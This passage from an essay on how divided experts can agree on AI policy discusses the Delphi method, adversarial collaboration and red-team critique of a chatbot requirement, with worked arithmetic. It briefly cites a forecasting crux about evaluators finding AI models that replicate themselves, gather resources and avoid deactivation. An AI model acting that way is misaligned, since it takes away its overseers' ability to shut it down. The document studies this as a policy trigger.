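*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a prominent recent study of AI risk, was closer to the RAND model than to Turoff's. It surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries, recruited through a database of researchers and other specialists, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited through the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Panellists needed either two years in a relevant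 job or three substantial contributions to research or policy.

The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) finished all of them. After the first round, panellists saw charts of the group's ratings along with the written comments, and could revise their own ratings. The list of 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository. Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of specialists ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

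For each risk, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers judged comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. Panellists did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

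On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm, came highest at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4). With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
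- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- concentration of power (11%)

The danger from developers or states racing one another fell from 16.6% to 7%. No risk fell below 5%.

Panellists also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most risks. They considered users and the affected public the most vulnerable, but rated the affected public's responsibility at only 2 or 3.

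For these two kinds of rating, Saeri and colleagues reported consensus when at least 90% of ratings lay within one point of the median and enough experts chose the median itself. The threshold for the second condition is more than 60% of experts in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement, so it isn't clear which the researchers applied. They did not test for consensus on the chances of catastrophe, which are averages. Experts "diverge sharply" on those, according to the paper's discussion of its limitations.

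The panellists agreed much less on priorities. Each could pick up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the panel, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5%, so the choices were not random, but almost three quarters of the panel left out even the most common one.

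### Rankings without requirements

Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". The study is fairly informative about who needs to act, but it doesn't settle what they should do. A finding that developers are primarily responsible for a risk gives them no specific duty that an inspector could check.

Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario vague because they feared that a more specific description, such as a share of national income, would anchor people on a number. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore an estimate of what unspecified measures would achieve, and it can't be attributed to any particular requirement. The study did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost,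 and Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on those questions.

Some of the panellists' comments come much closer to requirements. One proposed compulsory tests before deployment and reporting of incidents. Another suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, through which they would police one another and set minimum standards. The panel didn't vote on either. A Policy Delphi could have used such comments as its starting list.

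The comments also show why more data would not resolve some disagreements. One expert wanted users to bear more responsibility than developers for discriminatory results, arguing that manufacturers would end up making blunt knives if the law blamed them for knife crime. Another blamed "upstream" companies and compared them to social media platforms. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely about values and the disagreement over vulnerability as largely about facts.

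Even experts who agreed may have been rating different things. One panellist asked whether the risk that AI performs worse for some groups of people should include all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that can delay transplants for some patients. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients couldn't get, the two ways of counting could lead to very different results.

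Saeri and colleagues did not try to recruit a panel from opposed camps. They recorded panellists' employers, regions, gender and fields of expertise. Of the 227 people whose type of employer the paper lists, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. An employer is a poor guide to someone's camp, since a company's safety researcher may want tighter restrictions than a professor does. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.

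A panel's average estimate can depend almost entirely on its mix of critics and advocates. Suppose each critic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and each advocate at 1%. A panel of 18 critics and two advocates averages 22.6%, while one of two critics and 18 advocates averages 3.4%. The average passes 10% once eight of the 20 panellists are critics. Readers therefore can't work out from the average what critics and advocates each believe, though this doesn't mean that the published figures are too high.

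### The same opinions, a different consensus

The consensus criterion has the same weakness. In the example of 20 people rating developers' responsibility, every critic answers 5 and every advocate answers 2, and only the numbers in each camp change:

| Panel | Median | Ratings within one point of median | Consensus? | Gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 critics, 2 advocates | 5 | 90% | Yes, on 5 | 3 |
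| 17 critics, 3 advocates | 5 | 85% | No | 3 |
| 10 critics, 10 advocates | 3.5 | 0% | No | 3 |
| 2 critics, 18 advocates | 2 | 90% | Yes, on 2 | 3 |

The camps disagree completely in every row. Yet depending on the row, the study would report consensus that developers are primarily responsible, no consensus, or consensus that they are minimally responsible. The second condition doesn't change these results, because in both cases of consensus 90% of the panel chose the median itself. Only the last column, Schneider's measure, shows that the disagreement is the same in every row.

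A 90% agreement threshold might be demanding for a panel picked at random from a well-defined profession. When the panel has two camps, the threshold mainly tests whether the smaller one makes up more than a tenth of the panel. On a panel of 20 to 29 people, for example, the rest can reach consensus over the objections of two advocates, but three can prevent it.

Saeri and colleagues found that consensus was much more common at the extremes. Of the actor-risk combinations with a median vulnerability of 5, 81% met the consensus criterion, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. A median of 3 may mean that most people saw moderate vulnerability, or that some saw a great deal and others hardly any. Readers would need the full spread of ratings to tell which.

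### Learning or conformity

Opinions nearly always move closer together during a Delphi study. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that the spread of answers in RAND's experiments usually narrowed with every round. Participants may have learned from the feedback or reconsidered their answers, but they may also have moved towards the majority view.

Dalkey's 1967 paper describes an experiment in which 23 people answered 20 factual questions of the kind found in an almanac, received feedback, and answered again. The researchers asked a control group of 11 to reconsider their answers without giving them feedback or even reminding them of what they had first answered. On 18 of the 20 questions, the two groups converged by similar amounts, and the control group's second answers were just as accurate. Much of the convergence therefore seems to have come from reconsidering the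 questions, which people can do without a panel.

Feedback did have some effect. In the group that received it, the middle half of the second answers always fell inside the middle half of the first. In the control group this happened on only 13 questions. Social pressure or useful information could explain the difference, and Dalkey says the experiments could not determine how much each contributed. In later RAND experiments, people's movement between the first two rounds depended on their distance from both the group's median and the true answer, which suggests that both social pressure and information influenced them.

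More rounds don't necessarily help. Dalkey also tested ten graduate students, whose second-round answers were more accurate than their fourth-round ones. The students may have been tired, or the useful information may have run out by the second round. The experiment was tiny, but it is a good reason not to assume that a narrower spread means a better answer.

Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, went much further and judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, with possible value only as an informal exercise. That seems too harsh for a study meant to collect reasons. The criticism is harder to dismiss when a study offers its consensus as evidence, particularly if nobody can check whether the panel converged on the right answer, as with the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

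Comments in the 272-expert study show that some experts weighed each other's arguments. One changed ratings for competitive dynamics after reading others' comments and concluding that competition could lead companies to cut corners on safety. Another read the comments on system failures and still considered the companies that deploy AI extremely vulnerable. The researchers chose these excerpts for clarity and variety, so they can't show how common this was.

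Two features of the study could have affected how much experts changed their ratings. The questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, so a stable rating may reflect inertia as much as conviction. Panellists also saw language-model summaries of the comments, with the original comments below, and busy experts may have read only the summaries. At least one panellist responded to a summary itself, disputing the view it relayed that AI systems lack real goals.

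A future study could better separate learning from conformity by randomly dividing each camp into three groups. One would see only the reasons, another only the ratings, and the third neither. If people changed their ratings as much after seeing only the ratings as after seeing only the reasons, the reasons probably weren't what persuaded them. That wouldn't prove mindless conformity, since it can be sensible to give weight to what other experts think.

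### What a divided panel should publish

Before the first round, organisers should ask all panellists what they want done with the technology, and use the answers to assign them to camps. They can then publish every rating by camp and round. If critics move from 5 to 4 while advocates stay at 2, readers can see that the critics gave way. Both camps need to be reasonably large to preserve anonymity, because if a panel had only two advocates, each could work out the other's rating.

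A median isn't enough when a divided panel is asked what rate of wrongful attacks is acceptable. Ten advocates might settle on one in 10,000, while ten critics answer that no rate would be acceptable. Because the critics' answer isn't a number, the median would exclude it, and half the panel would have rejected the resulting pass mark.

Delphi studies should also publish panellists' reasons, labelled by camp, and should require reasons from the majority as well as the outliers. They should also publish the feedback that panellists saw between rounds. McKiernan (2007) warns that a facilitator can manipulate a panel by presenting its opinions unevenly, and that client confidentiality keeps many Delphi studies from public scrutiny.

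Dropouts can create a consensus without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 18 critics rate developers' responsibility at 5 and four advocates rate it at 2. Only 82% of the ratings are within a point of the median, so there is no consensus. If two advocates leave because they are tired of being outvoted, the figure rises to 90% and the study reports a consensus. In the 272-expert study, 58 people did not finish all three rounds. There is no record of which camp each expert belonged to, so readers can't tell whether one side left more often, although comparing the early ratings of those who left and those who stayed would give some indication.

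## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree have to work out together, before seeing any results, what would change their answers. A Delphi panellist can defend an answer without ever saying what would change it.

The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez set an early example in 1988. They had published conflicting findings on whether people do better at a task when they help to set the goal. Instead of exchanging critiques they designed new experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as go-between. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later championed the method under its present name. It usually has four parts:

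1. The adversaries design the study jointly, so that neither can later dismiss it as a bad test.
2. Before collecting data, they write down what each side predicts and which results would count against it.
3. A neutral arbiter whom both sides trust settles disputes about the design, and sometimes analyses the data.
4. The adversaries publish the results whichever side they favour, and each side can add a separate statement of what it still disputes.

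Separate statements would also be useful in a list of requirements, because both camps could sign it without giving up their objections. Some opponents write together without running experiments, as the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams did in a joint essay.

### How often adversaries change their minds

Complete reversals of view seem to be rare. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported a change of view, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their adversary had not moved enough. One arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't called for it because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

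These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and the 29 who replied had all finished or nearly finished a collaboration. Still, most of them thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations.

Opponents came closer together in a recent dispute about how people perceive minorities. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate it more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to organise the competing claims, identify the central disagreements and draft experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments,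 which showed that the overestimate was larger for minorities in people's own community. The camps' confidence in the main hypotheses then converged. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this with a collaboration that used no AI, so the models may have contributed little. The dispute was also about something two experiments could measure, which must have helped.

No experiment can test whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so people who disagree about that need a substitute, such as events in the next few years that both sides would treat as evidence.

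### From a tournament to a collaboration

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists in those threats, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

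Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with the arguments for long enough. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The subtitle changed from exploring the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to exploring its "limits".

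The project had 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics". The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament.

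The organisers sorted people into these groups by how likely each person thought a catastrophe was, so the groups don't quite match critics and advocates. The survey on military AI showed how poorly these estimates can predict what people want done.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. Their main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

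The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Outside events contributed a lot to this small convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the reaction of policymakers or the public to AI.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters beyond AI.

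Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the gap. In a survey at the end, each group gave a mostly accurate account of the other's best arguments. However, the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right, a notable omission that a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study on an online forum. The sceptics' own favourite argument was the reverse, that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems about right.

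Different expectations for the years to 2030 don't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The groups' forecasts differed on many of them, but learning the answer to any one would have removed at most a small part of their disagreement about catastrophe.

Longer-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also gave probabilities for a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population,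 or very low human well-being.

| When a bad outcome first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over the whole period the groups are fairly close, at 40% and 30%. They disagree mainly about this century, which any requirement written now would have to cover first.

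The last explanation is that the two groups differ on what counts as good evidence. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this to a difference in worldview. Readers of the forum summary objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusts many-step theoretical arguments on other subjects, and that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory because precedent counts against the prediction. Both objections seem fair, and a similar study on another topic could test them.

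### Measuring how much a crux matters

An event might change someone's mind completely but be so unlikely that it isn't worth waiting for. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each change of mind by its probability. They measured the size of a change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probabilities *a* and *b* are equal and grows as they move apart:

KL(a, b) = a × log(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

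The logarithms are to base 10. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the value of information is the change that a person should expect from learning the answer:

value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030, such as a breakthrough in controlling AI. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event occurred and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these must average 25%, because someone who expected to become less worried on average should already be less worried.

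- If the event occurs, the move from 25% to 6.2% has a divergence of 0.0536.
- If it doesn't, the move from 25% to 29.7% has a divergence of 0.0025.
- The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to this person, so the crux is worth about 5% of that maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the numbers to match a typical result. The median for participants' single most informative questions was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

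The groups cared about different questions. Among those with answers due by 2030, each group found it most informative to know whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group these people were alignment researchers, and for the sceptics they were superforecasters. Participants may have assumed that people whose judgement they trust would move only in response to good evidence, and probably weren't planning to follow the crowd.

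The value of discrimination measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together. It starts from their disagreement D, which adds the divergence between their estimates in both directions:

D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

value of discrimination = D now − [p × D if C + (1 − p) × D if not C]

Here *p* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, calculated by converting the geometric mean of their odds back into a probability. A positive value means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative value means they should expect to disagree more.

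### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". In one of its two versions, this was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the figures for the median pair, whom they called Blake and Yael.

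| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators report these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators report them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale, disagreement falls by 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues give the expected gap as 21.48 points, apparently because they took 5.35% off 22.7.)

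A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, raising Yael's estimate by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02. All the expected convergence comes from the case in which evaluators report no such finding and Yael's estimate falls slightly. Even then, it would still be 19.4%, presumably because most of the century would lie ahead.

The sceptics' low estimates also limit how far they can expect to raise them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%. Some pairs would still learn more than Blake and Yael, and for one pair the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement.

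Learning the answers to other questions would widen the disagreement. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. For the median pair, learning the answer would increase the expected disagreement by about 10%. It would strongly affect the concerned group's estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who responded wouldn't change theirs at all.

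All these figures are shaky. Participants gave most of their forecasts in about ten minutes. They answered one question twice, on the risk of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters, the second larger than the first, happened by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% in the quick version and 17% when participants spent about an hour on it. With only 11 people in each group, many of the rankings could also be due to chance.

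### Track records do not settle the dispute

If one camp predicted the next few years much better than the other, people might reasonably trust its predictions about 2100 more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

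| Achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Most of the sceptics in the 2023 project were superforecasters from this tournament, so the results are a reason to give less weight to their expectation of slow progress. The results are a much weaker reason to accept the concerned group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

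The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered energy technology and weapons. Both expected too much from green hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Neither group's forecasting record therefore yet justifies removing the other's requirements.

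### Turning a shared crux into a conditional requirement

A crux can make a good trigger for a conditional requirement even if it is expected to change few minds. Its value of information is low when people think the event is unlikely, but a conditional requirement depends on what they would want if the event happened. The median sceptic gave the METR finding only a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it occurred. Sceptics who are confident that the trigger will never occur also have little to lose by agreeing to the requirement.

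One possible requirement based on this crux is that if METR or a comparable evaluator finds the three abilities in a model, the developer must not release it until the same evaluator confirms that the developer can reliably shut it down. The study's participants didn't draft or vote on such a requirement, and the forecasting question would need more work before it could serve as a trigger.

The question set no threshold, leaving evaluators to decide what counts as "effective" replication or resource gathering. One sceptic objected that a model might have the abilities "only barely". A separate, unconditional requirement to run the tests is also necessary, because otherwise a developer could avoid the trigger by never testing for them.

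Both camps must also see the trigger as a sign of danger. Some concerned participants said that the METR finding would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators were catching problems in time. Participants were even more divided about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten would worry more about catastrophe, eight would worry less and four wouldn't change their estimates. Explosive growth would therefore make a poor trigger, even though it was the most informative question for the concerned group.

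Some triggers would come too late to prevent serious harm. Two AI disasters of increasing size would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1.3%, but the second would count only if it killed at least 100,000 people or caused $10 billion in damage.

The forecasts also can't show whether a requirement would work. A participant asked about the risk if the United States made testing compulsory might have taken the law as a sign that AI had become frightening enough to force Congress to act. The answer would then reflect both the law's effect and the reason for passing it.

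The bigger problem for the concerned camp is that the trigger may never occur. By Yael's figures, 13.3 of the 22.9 points of risk lie in futures where evaluators have reported nothing by the end of 2030 (68.5% × 19.4%). The requirement would not have taken effect by then in those futures, though it might later. Adding it to the list would still give the concerned camp some protection. But Yael would have good reason to refuse if it replaced a requirement that applied from the start, since the delay would weaken the list.

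### When the probability matters

People who disagree widely about the likelihood of a risk can still want the same safeguard. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 at 1%, while the median concerned participant put it at 32%. Yet one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since both were "too damn high".

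The argument works well for cheap safeguards. On a simple view of costs and benefits, a safeguard is worth having if

risk × share of the risk it removes × loss > cost

Suppose that a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk, and that everyone values avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. The most that each person should be willing to pay is then:

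| Person | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.1% | $0.1 trillion |
| Median sceptic after the METR finding | 1% | $1 trillion |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | $25 trillion |

All of them would accept a testing programme that cost $10 billion. The sceptic would find a $500 billion safeguard too expensive at first, but would accept it after the METR finding. A conditional requirement helps most in this case, because the camps can agree in advance on something that only one of them would accept today. Only the concerned participant would think a long pause in AI development was worth $5 trillion, even after the finding, so estimates of 1% and 25% would still lead to different policies on a pause.

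The camps may also disagree about the other numbers. Many sceptics expected society to react to early signs of danger without being told to, so they might think a given safeguard would remove much less than a tenth of the risk.

If extinction were so bad that any chance of it justified any safeguard, the two sceptics who ended the project at 0.0001% would have to support the pause too, and anyone who saw the slightest chance of extinction from another technology would have to support pausing that technology. A pause might also create dangers, for example by giving a less careful developer time to catch up. That risk might be worth taking if the chance of extinction is 25%, but at 0.0001% it could easily be larger than the risk the pause was meant to reduce.

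## Red teams, blue teams and assigned opposition

An adversarial collaboration needs real opponents who will spend weeks on it. Assigned opposition is easier to organise, because the people arguing against a proposal don't have to disagree with it. For a draft requirement, a blue team writes and defends the text while a red team looks for flaws in it. At AI companies, "red teaming" usually means attacking a working system, but here the red team attacks only the wording.

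### Breaking a requirement for a medical chatbot

Suppose a company is building a health chatbot. The blue team's first draft of a requirement reads: "If a user reports chest pain, the chatbot must advise them to get medical help." The red team has to describe a case in which the chatbot meets this requirement and someone is still harmed. A referee from neither team rules on each case and records the reason.

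| Red team's case | Ruling | Reason | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot tells a man with crushing chest pain to see his doctor next week | Accepted | This counts as medical help, and he could die waiting | The chatbot's first sentence must tell the user to call an ambulance |
| A woman writes that her chest is tight and her arm feels heavy, but never mentions pain | Accepted | The rule depends on one word | The rule applies to any symptom on a list that emergency doctors have approved |
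| A teenager whose chest is sore from press-ups gets the ambulance advice | Accepted, but the referee rejects blue's first repair | False alarms waste ambulances, but adding "where appropriate" would leave nothing to test | Doctors specify which answers to follow-up questions rule out an emergency |
| A user has a dangerous symptom and doesn't mention it | Rejected | The chatbot can't act on something it doesn't know | None |
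| The chatbot should not discuss symptoms at all | Unresolved | This is an objection to the product, and no rewording would meet it | None; the objection goes to whoever decides whether to build it |

The third case shows how a requirement can be weakened. A blue team can escape almost any awkward case by making the requirement vaguer or narrower, so the referee has to rule on the repair as well as the objection. Comparing each version with the previous one makes any weakening easy to see.

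Rejected cases stay in the log because the referee may be wrong. A later reader of the fourth ruling might point out that the chatbot could have asked about other symptoms. The fifth objection also stays because, like the moral objection to autonomous weapons, it isn't for the referee to settle.

The amended requirement still needs a test. People who haven't seen the doctors' list could write several hundred messages in everyday language, and testers could count how often the chatbot gives the right advice. The exercise ends when the red team has no new cases, though that might only mean this team has run out of ideas.

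### Attacking a plan or proposing another

The red team in this example is doing devil's advocacy, which means attacking a proposal without having to offer a better one. In dialectical inquiry, the opposing group identifies the proposal's assumptions, reverses them and builds a rival plan on the reversed ones. The blue team assumed that users can describe their symptoms well enough for a chatbot to sort them. A rival group could assume that frightened people describe symptoms badly and propose that the chatbot pass every such conversation to a nurse, an idea the red team might not reach by attacking the wording.

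Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking in a 1986 laboratory study. In both methods, half of a group drafted recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The other half then criticised the draft (devil's advocacy) or wrote a counter-plan from opposing assumptions (dialectical inquiry), and the two halves argued until they could agree. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

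The advantage of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over consensus seems better supported than the ranking of the two methods. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either method did better than their average member, unlike the consensus groups. However, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, reversed the 1986 ranking when they gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer.

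Charles Schwenk addressed the dispute over the two methods with meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) covered research in strategic management, and a second meta-analysis followed in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), the second found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In much of the underlying research, everyone received an expert's plan but only some received a critique of it, so the comparison group heard no opposition at all.

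In De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis, teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. These are correlations, and struggling teams may argue more, but an organiser shouldn't assume that adding conflict will always help.

### When the critic is only pretending

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that people respond differently to someone who is playing a part. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments that tested this by keeping the arguments identical.

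In the first, groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Partitions separated the members, who communicated by computer. Each participant favoured an award below $150,000. The messages they saw seemed to come from the other three members, but the researchers had written them all. In some groups everyone appeared to agree, while in others one member appeared to argue for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate.

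Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their original view, and the exercise apparently helped them convince themselves that they were right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether devil's advocacy works better when the group knows that the advocate believes the assigned position. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested solutions. The researchers compared sincere dissent with three versions of devil's advocacy, in which the advocate's real view was unknown, opposed to the assigned position or in line with it. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. Advocates known to believe the assigned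 position did no better than the other two kinds. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player because they can't persuade someone who is acting.

These results are consistent with Schweiger's, since an assigned critic can be better than none but worse than a sincere one. They also cover only part of a red team's purpose, because Nemeth and colleagues counted the ideas that a dissenter prompted in other people, while a red team mainly produces its own list of cases. And because the arguments were scripted, the experiments left out the different knowledge that real critics bring, which may be their biggest advantage.

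German researchers studied groups whose members really disagreed beforehand. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 groups a hiring decision that they could get right only by pooling what each member knew. Groups that started out divided chose the best candidate more often, even when no member had favoured that candidate at first.

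The two kinds of opposition may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing choice. This tendency weakened in groups that had real disagreement and also gave one member the role of devil's advocate.

### Team B and the Soviet threat

Even sincere dissenters can produce a misleading report if their instructions favour one conclusion. US intelligence agencies wrote an annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of executives, retired officers and public figures, thought these estimates were too reassuring. In 1976 it persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to give three outside "B Teams" the same data as the official analysts. Two teams studied missile accuracy and air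 defences. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one now usually called "Team B".

Team B's mandate, as printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalls asking whether the team should judge between competing views or advocate one, and being told to make as strong a case as possible if the team disagreed with the estimate. The team concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans.

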